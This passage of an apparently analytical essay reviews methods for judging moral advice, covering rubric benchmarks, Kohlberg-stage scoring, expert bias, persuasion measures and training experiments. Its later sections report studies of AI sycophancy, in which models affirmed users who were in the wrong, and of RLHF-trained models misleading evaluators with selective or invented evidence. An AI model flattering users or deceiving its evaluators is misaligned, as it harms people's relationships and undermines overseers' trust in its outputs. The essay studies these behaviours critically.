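GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, compared with 0 for the public's answers, so judges would prefer its answer to the public's about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers had removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant detail, so anyone analysing a scenario first had to work out what mattered in it. The table gives the scores for picking out relevant features, with the implied chance of beating the public's answer in brackets:

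| Model | Published dilemmas | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions in the first experiment, but three did so in the second. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard dilemmas overstate models' ability by sparing them the hardest part of the task, which is picking out the relevant details. That is plausible, and the models may also have seen the published dilemmas in training. But the second experiment also had a new group of 22 people write the public's answers, and most of its judges lived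 in Britain instead of North America. If the new writers were better than the first group, every model would have done worse by comparison. Showing the same scenarios with and without the irrelevant detail would establish whether that detail caused the change. It would be worth doing this with current models, since the six tested are now old.

The philosophers' answers to the new scenarios did not do significantly better than the public's on any of the five questions. They scored higher than any of the models for reaching clear conclusions, but their score of 0.10 was not significant and would mean winning only about 52 per cent of comparisons with the public. Kilov and colleagues, who had expected the philosophers to win, suggest that the public reasoned about as well as the philosophers. Another possibility is that the philosophers reasoned better but the judges, all lay people, could not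 tell. The selection of answers also slightly favoured the public, because for each scenario the researchers entered the best of about five answers from the public but the best of only three from philosophers. Having philosophers judge the same pairs without knowing who wrote them would help to separate these explanations.

The judges agreed with one another somewhat more than they would have by chance. In an average comparison, 72 per cent of them in the first experiment and 73 per cent in the second chose the more popular answer. With roughly nine to twelve judges per comparison, random choices would average 61 to 64 per cent on this measure, because the more popular answer always gets at least half the votes. The agreement could reflect a shared preference for longer or better-written answers, because the researchers did not match the answers for style.

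### Scoring reasoning against a list of criteria

A list of criteria leaves less room for style to influence the score. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria for each case. They gave each criterion a weight from +3, for something critically important to include, to −3, for something critically detrimental. The criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. A piece of reasoning satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it, so that in outline

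score = 100 × (weight of satisfied criteria / weight of all criteria)

with all weights counted as positive. A short rubric for Nadia's dilemma might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | "Keep your promise" | "Go to the coast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the neighbour gave up another lift | +3 | satisfied | not satisfied |
| Takes Nadia's exhaustion into account | +2 | satisfied | satisfied |
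| Suggests looking for another driver | +1 | not satisfied | not satisfied |
| Advises her to lie to the neighbour | −3 | satisfied (avoids it) | satisfied (avoids it) |
| Score | | 8/9 = 89 | 5/9 = 56 |

The rubric ranks the two pieces of advice correctly, but the coast version still gets more than half marks although it omits the fact that should reverse its recommendation. A full-length rubric would penalize the omission even less. *MoReBench* averages 23 criteria per case, with an average weight of about 2.25, so leaving out one critically important consideration lowers the score by only about 6 points out of 100. Because the score is a sum of weights, the experts can mark a consideration as very important but not as decisive. An experimenter using such a rubric to identify unsound advice would need a separate rule that some omissions are enough to fail the advice.

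The rubrics are better at scoring reasoning independently of its verdict. For 30 cases, the researchers asked one group of experts to write reasoning of low, medium and high quality, and another group to write high-quality reasoning for the opposite verdict. The two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which gives no sign that the rubrics favoured one side. The rubrics also distinguished between the three levels of quality, but *Notes on MoReBench*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that they did not separate medium from high quality well. That matters less for detecting bad advice, although experts asked to write badly may produce worse reasoning than advisers usually do.

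Even the experts' best reasoning scored well below full marks, so a model can miss many criteria and still reason at least as well as an expert would in 500 words.

### Considerations that the experts left out

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* raises the related objection that *MoReBench* asked experts to list considerations but asked models to write an analysis. In its experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rubrics for 100 cases, as the experts had. The models' rubrics contained 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' criteria by weight, according to a language model that compared the lists. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72 against the experts' rubrics.

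These percentages are hit rates with no false-alarm rate. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, reached 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small models may be able to identify what matters in a moral dilemma, or the comparison may count any vaguely similar criterion as a match. Comparing the experts' rubric for one dilemma with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would show how many matches come from generic entries such as "considers everyone affected". An even more useful figure would be the percentage of one expert's criteria that a second expert would list independently. If that were 60 per cent, the models' 89 per cent would seem to reflect a lenient comparison more than skill.

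The experts and the models also each listed considerations that the other had missed. In one case, a journalist, Alex, must decide whether to write a retrospective about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the experts' rubric included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric was the only one to include the unfinished investigation and the possibility that Alex, a lifelong fan, might be biased. All four points are reasonable, but a reader who raised either of the last two would get no credit for it under the experts' rubric.

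Across 100 cases and 11 models, the paper reports 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts', a ratio of 2.26 to 1. This ratio overstates how much the experts missed. Much of the surplus consists of criteria about framing, practical wisdom and acknowledging uncertainty, such as whether the reasoning connects to the conclusion. The counts are much closer for consequences, duties, rights and roles combined, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts. Some models also wrote much longer lists, which gave them more chances to include criteria that the experts' rubrics lacked.

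The paper also criticises the wording of the criteria. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would satisfy, but GPT-5.4 judged many of them too specific and rewrote them. After a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44 per cent of the criteria had changed. For example, an expert had required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing. With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

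The original criterion does seem too narrow, but looser criteria will raise almost any adviser's score, including a bad one's. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so either the two reason about equally well or the rubrics no longer separate them. *MoReBench*'s texts of known quality could help decide which. If the low-quality texts still scored low under the rewritten rubrics, the rewrite would be an improvement. The paper acknowledges that the current rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation coheres with the considerations behind it, so the method could miss a text that mentions every relevant consideration but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

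### Correcting for a reader's own opinion

Researchers can score a text with a rubric, but to measure how well a person recognises good arguments, they also have to account for that person's own opinions. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic mattered more to their evaluation of arguments than the arguments' quality did.

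Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed the Argument Evaluation Test in the 1990s to separate the two influences. Participants first say how far they agree with 23 opinions on social and political issues. Later they read a short exchange about each opinion, in which a fictional character called Dale states the opinion and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. The instructions tell participants to set aside their own views and rate the strength of Dale's reply from 1 to 4. Eight experts (six academic philosophers, plus Stanovich and West) rated the same replies, and the median of their ratings is the standard.

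The researchers then run a separate regression for each participant, which estimates how far the participant's ratings follow the experts' ratings and how far they follow the participant's own opinions:

rating = constant + a × (experts' rating) + b × (own prior agreement)

Suppose that Ella and Farid each rate four arguments. By coincidence, they hold the same opinions:

| Argument | Experts' rating | Prior agreement | Ella's rating | Farid's rating |
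|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ella gives the two arguments that the experts consider strong an average of 3.5 and the two weak ones an average of 1.5. Her ratings differ by 2 points where the experts' differ by 3, so her a is 0.67. She gives the arguments for conclusions she agrees with an average of 3 and the others an average of 2, so her b is 0.33. For Farid, a is 0.33 and b is 0.67. (The actual test standardises the ratings first, which would give Ella 0.89 and 0.45.) Comparing averages is enough here only because strong and weak arguments are equally common on both sides. With real items, the regression has to separate the effect of quality from that of opinion.

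Ella and Farid have the same average rating and give identical ratings to arguments 1 and 4. A study that used only those two arguments would make both look like excellent judges. Arguments 2 and 3 distinguish them, because these pair good reasoning with a conclusion the reader rejects, or bad reasoning with one the reader accepts. A study of moral advice likewise needs to show each rater both kinds of text. Park and colleagues used both kinds in their experiment but showed each participant only one text, so they could not estimate a and b for any individual.

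The regression corrects for the participants' opinions but not for the experts'. If most of the experts opposed some policy and rated arguments against it slightly too highly, a reader who judged every argument perfectly would get a lower value of a than she should. An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing experts who disagree with one another about the conclusions.

### Rating arguments by quality or by side

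The Moral Competence Test, by the psychologist Georg Lind, needs no panel of experts to rate its arguments. Participants read about someone who has made a difficult decision, say whether they think it was right, and then rate six arguments for the decision and six against it. Each argument represents one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At the middle stages, they appeal to the expectations of others and to rules, and at the highest, to abstract principles that apply to everybody.

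The result is the C-score, which is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that the stage of the arguments accounts for. The full test has two dilemmas. In a smaller version for Nadia's case, three people might rate a low-stage, a middle-stage and a high-stage argument on each side, from −4 to +4:

| Rater | For keeping the promise (low, middle, high) | Against keeping it (low, middle, high) | C-score |
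|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | +3, +3, +3 | −3, −3, −3 | 0 |
| Hugo | −3, 0, +3 | −3, 0, +3 | 100 |
| Ines | 0, +2, +4 | −4, −2, 0 | 40 |

Gita looks only at which side an argument is on, Hugo looks only at its stage, and Ines looks at both. Her average rating is 0 and the squares of her six ratings add up to 40. Her averages for the three stages are −2, 0 and +2. If each of her ratings were replaced with the average for its stage, the squares would add up to 16, which is 40 per cent of 40. In Lind's terms, people with low scores use arguments to defend a decision they have already made, while people with high scores use them to examine it.

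This is a good way to test whether somebody can appreciate an opponent's argument, and a test of moral advice could use it. But the C-score measures only how consistent the ratings are. If Hugo reversed all his ratings, so that he preferred appeals to punishment on both sides, his score would still be 100. Researchers have to look at the ratings themselves to see which arguments he prefers.

The test also treats an argument's stage as a measure of its quality. In Nadia's case, a high-stage argument for going to the coast might be that every person has a right to decide how to spend her own time. The principle is respectable, but it ignores the promise and the neighbour's lost appointment. A low-stage argument for driving the neighbour might be that he will be angry if she doesn't, which is at least true and relevant.

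### Language that sounds mature

Language models show what happens when a standard rewards principled language. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked 13 models about six dilemmas, including one about breaking a promise, and had other language models assign each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages. They compared the results with approximate figures for people from earlier research:

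| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

By this standard even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, reasons more maturely than most adults, with an average stage of 5.17. Kasat and colleagues propose instead that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The best evidence that the stages reflect style is their text analysis. Answers with denser meaning and more complex syntax tended to receive higher stages (r = 0.61 and 0.55), but coherence, which is much closer to soundness than complex syntax is, did not predict stage once they controlled for other features.

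They also report that some models gave high-stage justifications for lower-stage choices. This is harder to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. The same choice, such as keeping a promise, can come from respect for persons or from a wish to avoid a scolding. A clearer sign of incoherence would be an answer whose stated principle forbids the action it recommends.

The results do not establish that the models lack moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, and that the scoring models had similar training and may reward the same rhetoric. No human raters checked the stages. The three scoring models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but their scores for individual answers may still have differed. Even so, a test that nearly every model passes is a poor standard for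 soundness. An adviser could learn to talk about dignity and universal rights and get a high score whether or not its advice was sound.

### How reliable experts are

Professional philosophers' moral judgments depend on some things that should not matter, which is a problem for using expert judgment as the standard instead of popularity or mature language. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers about as much as other people. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested philosophers under conditions where expertise was more likely to help. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and used variants of the trolley problem that most philosophers would recognise at once.

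Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it towards one person, or pushing or dropping one person into its path. People who rated the diversion second were more likely to give both cases the same rating. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent did so when the diversion came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 per cent, but the difference between the two groups' shifts was not statistically significant.

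Wording had an even larger effect. In another scenario, philosophers chose between a policy with a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79 per cent chose the gamble, compared with only 32 per cent when they were described by how many would be saved. Half the participants in the study were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long as the other participants on the trolley cases, but order and wording affected them no less.

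Horvath and Wiegmann's results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* are slightly more encouraging. They tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and lay people. The same contrast between lives saved and lives lost again affected both groups. In a case about diverting a shark, describing the result as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman significantly affected only the lay people. However, Horvath and Wiegmann concede that this effect would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the philosophers' overall advantage was not significant.

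Tobia and colleagues argue that a defence of philosophers' expertise requires their intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less susceptible to irrelevant influences. These studies give little support to the second claim. But they concern verdicts on cases, and judging an argument is a different task. A philosopher whose opinion of the trolley problem depends on what she read first may still be excellent at noticing that an adviser has contradicted himself. The studies therefore give a good reason not to treat a philosopher's verdict as the correct answer, but a weaker reason to distrust her when she identifies a particular gap in an argument. They also suggest some simple precautions, such as randomising the order in which experts see the texts.

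How much experts agree also depends on what they are judging. When two experts independently decided whether models' answers met the criteria in *MoReBench*, their agreement was high (Cohen's κ = 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is a narrow question about what a text contains, not what it should contain. Broader questions about quality produce more disagreement. In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published 320 arguments from online debates that three annotators had rated on 15 aspects of quality. Agreement was only moderate even for overall quality, at about 0.5 on a similar scale (Krippendorff's α). The two statistics are not strictly comparable and the tasks differed, but it is unsurprising that people agree more easily on whether an argument mentions the neighbour's appointment than on whether the argument is good.

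### The charge of circularity

Agreement among experts would not show that they can recognise sound moral reasoning. We use them as the standard for judging whether readers can recognise it, but only other experts have checked that they can do so themselves. Moral philosophers cannot prove their skill by winning, as chess players can, and their credentials are a doctorate and the respect of colleagues who also have doctorates. If readers and experts disagree, the readers are counted as wrong by definition, even if the experts share a mistake. The experts behind *MoReBench* could easily share some, since 83 per cent came from the United States, Britain or Canada and 74 per cent were men.

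The best reply is that experts can qualify as judges by detecting flaws that exist regardless of their opinion, such as planted contradictions and invented facts. Candidates can read a mix of texts with these flaws and clean controls, and the experimenters can keep only those with a high d′, whatever their qualifications. This might exclude some philosophers and admit some lay people. The standard would then rest on judges who have shown their skill on a task with known answers, much as a laboratory tests an instrument on known samples before using it on unknown ones.

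That skill may not carry over to omissions, because a judge who spots every contradiction can still be wrong about which considerations matter. Recruiting judges who disagree about the verdict helps here. If judges who would tell Nadia to go to the coast also say that advice to go must deal with the lost appointment, their view of the omission cannot come from a preference for the other verdict. Each judge should also have to name the missing consideration, so that anyone can check whether it is in the case. Language models could suggest more considerations for the judges to accept or reject, since the models' rubrics included reasonable points that the experts had missed.

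Judges from opposing sides will still disagree about some omissions. An experimenter can leave those out of the test, but they will tend to come from the most contested moral questions, so a reader's score would be weak evidence of how well she judges advice on abortion or euthanasia.

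## Rated quality compared with belief change and independent checks

After judges have settled which advice is sound, an experimenter must decide what to measure in readers. A flaw in the advice can affect how readers rate it without affecting how much it changes their beliefs, or the reverse.

Suppose readers learn that Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour and would rather go to the coast, but hear nothing about his niece. They say how strongly she ought to keep the promise, from 0 to 100. Then they read one of two texts, rate its quality from 0 to 100, and answer the first question again. Both texts tell her to keep the promise. The sound one explains that the neighbour turned down his niece's lift because of it, and the unsound one points out that he once lent Nadia a ladder. The experiment could come out in either of these ways:

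| Result | Text | Average rating | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ratings separate the texts | Sound | 75 | +10 |
| | Unsound | 40 | +10 |
| Only belief change separates the texts | Sound | 60 | +20 |
| | Unsound | 60 | +5 |

In the first result, readers saw that the ladder was a poor reason but followed the recommendation anyway, perhaps out of deference. An experimenter who measured only belief change would wrongly conclude that readers couldn't tell the texts apart. The ratings would mislead in the second result, where readers may have rated the texts for tone, which was equally kind in both, while the news about the niece changed their view of what Nadia owed her neighbour.

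Someone has to compare each text with the facts of the case to find out which is sound, because neither column shows this. If the adviser had invented the niece's lift, readers could not have known, and both columns would look the same.

### Rated and actual persuasiveness

People who run health campaigns often choose between draft advertisements by asking an audience which one is more convincing. Communication researchers call this judgment perceived message effectiveness, and they call the change a message produces in attitudes or behaviour its actual effectiveness. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58 per cent of pairs, which did not differ significantly from chance. The true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 66 per cent, so ratings may help a little, but people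 who relied on them would often pick the wrong advertisement. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings on the two measures was −0.05.

Defenders of ratings had relied on a different figure. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that ratings were useful for testing messages. O'Keefe objects that this is a correlation between people, whereas a campaign needs to know about messages. The two can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with three readers for each text:

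| Text | Ratings out of 10 | Average rating | Belief change | Average belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| B | 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |

Among the six readers, those who gave higher ratings generally changed their minds more (the correlation is 0.66). But text B changed minds more, even though text A has the higher average rating. O'Keefe missed this point in 2018 and later quoted his own paper as a particularly clear example of the mistake. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (2024) finds the same error elsewhere in communication research, such as the inference that more absorbing stories persuade better because more absorbed readers are more persuaded.

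O'Keefe suggests that ratings partly measure how ready someone is to change. A smoker who is about to quit finds anti-smoking advertisements convincing, and then quits, whether or not the advertisements had any influence. Similarly, a reader who was already inclined to let Nadia off her promise might both admire the coast version and move towards it easily. So although Wolff found that people who rated advice as more helpful were more likely to change their decisions, the advice with the best ratings may not change the most decisions.

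Researchers on AI persuasion still use the 0.41 figure to justify their measures. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) measured persuasion by asking participants in Britain to each rate how persuasive ten advertisements were.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) argues that newer evidence answers the critics, citing a trial in which Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 1,514 American teenagers to watch either anti-vaping advertisements or neutral videos over three weeks. Those who saw the advertisements thought the videos had more effect on them (3.89 against 2.91 out of 5) and ended up less open to vaping (2.18 against 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 4). But the neutral videos showed black text on a white screen about subjects like nicotine farming, so the trial only tested whether ratings could distinguish an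 advertisement from a video that wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

The trial also made a harder comparison, between advertisements about damage to health and advertisements about addiction. Teenagers rated the health advertisements significantly higher (3.99 against 3.80), but their openness to vaping afterwards was nearly the same (2.16 against 2.21, p = 0.445). The small difference was in the direction the ratings predicted, and a larger trial might confirm it. But comparing two pieces of moral advice is much more like comparing two advertisements than comparing an advertisement with a video about farming, and the trial does not refute O'Keefe for comparisons between such similar messages.

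The teenagers' answers to questions such as how much an advertisement discouraged them from vaping predicted their openness to vaping better than their ratings of how convincing or informative it was. This is unsurprising, since the first kind of question nearly measures the outcome itself. Experiments on moral advice mostly use the second kind, such as ratings of how thoughtful or trustworthy the advice is.

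Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring attitudes directly. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (2024) describes another O'Keefe review of 317 studies that compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per cent). For intentions, the figure was 102 of 109 (94 per cent). Asking people what Nadia should do is therefore a much better way to find out how far advice changes people's views than asking how persuasive the advice was.

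### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

Ratings and belief change can also both favour the worse advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies that affirm users' actions even when the users were in the wrong. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either a reply that affirmed the poster's actions or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds of live chat. The model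 affirmed some participants' actions and disapproved of others'.

The table shows how far the sycophantic groups differed from the others on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Rated quality of the reply | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying label | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
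| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more and were more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those with the sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the other group. Some participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

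An experimenter with only the ratings and the effect on beliefs would have seen two measures that supported each other. A third measure, the forum's verdict, gives reason to think that something went wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the same standard to test 11 models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of the posts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, and report that their findings held up when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead.

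A majority of online workers is still popular opinion, though, so Kilov and colleagues' objection to using it as an answer key applies to both groups. The vote also covers only the verdict, so a reply that agreed with the forum for a terrible reason could count as the good one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is some evidence that the reasoning differed too. The coast version of Nadia's advice has roughly the same flaw. But since the two kinds of reply always differed in verdict, we can't tell whether participants overlooked the missing perspective or just liked being told they were right.

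The live chats included no independent judgment of who was in the right. Participants described their own quarrels, and the model took their side or opposed them depending on which group they were in. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them a firmer belief that they were right could be an improvement. This experiment is the most realistic of the three, and it shows that affirmation makes people less willing to apologise, but it did not measure how often they owed anyone an apology.

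None of the experiments had a neutral condition either. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Part of each difference in the table may therefore come from the disapproving reply making people doubt themselves, rather than from the flattering reply.

In the second experiment, ratings also changed without a detectable change in beliefs. Half the participants believed that another person had written the reply, and half believed that an AI had. Believing that a person had written the same text raised its rated quality by 0.64 points and trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points. It had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, and neither did a warm, human-like tone in the first experiment. The second experiment's result matches Landes and colleagues' finding that people can rate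 advisers differently and still move about equally far towards their advice.

### Approval and correctness where answers are known

Developers use human approval to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. The first model can therefore pick up the judges' weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that human raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. It also describes OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

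Questions with known answers provide the clearest test of whether such training raises approval more than quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with such questions. In the reading task, a small model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The reading task appears twice in the table because the researchers trained one model on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and another on general preferences between chatbot answers.

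| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely increased how often the model's answers were correct. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that did not work. On problems where the model's program failed both before and after training, evaluators approved it 18.3 points more often afterwards. They seem to have become worse at telling working programs from broken ones, because if they had only become more generous, they would also have approved more of the working programs.

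In the first reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. They had only three minutes, too little time to read passages of several thousand words carefully, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Their feedback suggested that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle causal fallacies. These flaws resemble the omissions, inventions and unsupported steps that other experimenters deliberately insert into moral reasoning.

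The study is now weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed its code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their criticism is about how the models learned, however. The evaluators did approve of more wrong answers after the training, so the study is still a good example of approval rising without correctness improving.

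Training models to persuade a judge in debates made the judge more accurate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The models debated copies of themselves on questions with known answers, and the researchers measured how often a model won separately from how often the judge favoured the correct answer. Each debater faced an opponent that could win by exposing its mistakes, whereas Nadia reads the coast version alone, with nobody to bring up the niece.

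These results apply only partly to moral advice. The evaluators in the reading task depended on the model to tell them what was in the passage, but Nadia knows her own situation better than any chatbot does. She would notice at once if it invented a niece, so the reading task probably exaggerates how easily an adviser could mislead her about her own situation. She would be in the evaluators' position, though, if the advice depended on something she could not easily check, such as how soon the hospital could offer another appointment.

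It may be too optimistic in another respect. Someone with enough time can prove that an answer about a passage is wrong, whatever the evaluator believes, but a person who approves of bad moral advice may never find out that it was bad. Developers would also have more trouble noticing that training had raised approval without improving the advice, because they would have no correct answers to compare it with. The effect sizes in the table are therefore no guide to what would happen with moral questions.

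### Rewarding a model for better moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tried a similar experiment on moral questions. They rewarded a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, for producing arguments it judged better than its others. They hoped a model that argued well would also judge well.

The training material came from four nineteenth-century novels, with the largest share from *Les Misérables*. A larger model extracted dilemmas in which two duties conflict. To rule out easy compromises, a logic program then checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but not together with the other. This left 156 dilemmas. The model being trained had to argue each one from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and care ethics.

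For each combination of dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight answers and then compared every answer with every other, which makes 28 pairs. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality, taken from Wachsmuth and colleagues' work, before naming an overall winner. The researchers turned the results into a score for each answer with a formula that allows for ties:

probability that A beats B = e^(A's score) / (e^(A's score) + ν × e^(B's score))

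Here ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. If two answers have equal scores and ν is 1.5, each wins 40 per cent of the time and they tie the other 20 per cent. Training then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it scored below.

The researchers added several safeguards against rewarding the wrong things:

- The model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped. If it changed its preference, the result counted as a tie.
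- An answer that was longer than the others in its group lost points in proportion to its extra length.
- The reward acted directly only on the visible answer and not on the model's preceding chain of thought, because training that targets answers can still distort the thinking behind them.

The length penalty worked as designed but didn't prevent answers from growing from an average of 780 words to 1,078. It compared each answer only with the other seven in its group, so when all eight got longer together, none was penalized for the increase.

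The researchers also compared the judge model's choices with crowd workers' ratings of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. The model gave the same answer whichever argument came first for about two-thirds of the pairs, and in those cases it chose the argument with the higher human rating 78.5 per cent of the time. Its agreement with people rose from 55 per cent where they had hardly any preference to 93 per cent where their preference was strongest. But the human scores were shares of favourable ratings, so a judge that reproduces them is predicting approval and may miss the same flaws that people miss.

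After training, the researchers tested the model on three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Better if | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | Reverses its verdict when the options change places | lower | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| ELEPHANT | Accepts the user's framing | lower | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Takes the narrator's side, whichever party narrates | lower | 45.3% | 44.0% |
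| MORABLES | Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | higher | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model was much more consistent when the options changed places, but slightly worse on two other measures. A third measure, which the researchers call moral sycophancy, fell too little to count as an improvement. Anyone who had tested only for consistency would have thought the training worked.

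The researchers also produced this kind of consistency without any training, by putting four randomly chosen sample answers into the original model's prompt. Reversals fell to 4.3 per cent, fewer than after training, but the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4 per cent of posts. A low reversal rate can therefore come from a model that always commits to the first verdict suggested to it, and such a model will hardly ever correct anyone.

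The framing figures reliably show only the direction of change. The model scored its own replies on this measure. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rate of accepting the user's framing was 54.3 per cent before training and 58.6 per cent afterwards. Both sets of scores show a rise, but their rates differ by a factor of about ten.

Two of the benchmarks also contain moral assumptions. ELEPHANT counts accepting the user's framing as a failure. That is fair if Nadia asks how to cancel on her neighbour gracefully and the adviser never asks whether she should. But if she asks how to tell her employer that she won't lie for him, the adviser would be right to accept her framing. MORABLES allows only one correct moral for each fable, though readers have drawn different lessons from the same fables for centuries.

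The measure of moral sycophancy assumes the least about who is right. ELEPHANT presents the same conflict once from each side, and a model fails if it supports whoever is speaking. People can object to this inconsistency without knowing who was right, just as they can object to an adviser who treats two relevantly similar cases differently. Supporting both sides can be reasonable when neither has done anything wrong, but a model that does so in 44 per cent of conflicts is probably not basing its answers on who is right. Rewarding it for better arguments barely changed that.

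Training did make the model use "must" and "should" more, and "because", "although" and "even if" less. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured. The drop in "although" and "even if" could mean that the answers included fewer opposing considerations or only that they were phrased differently, and word counts can't distinguish between the two.

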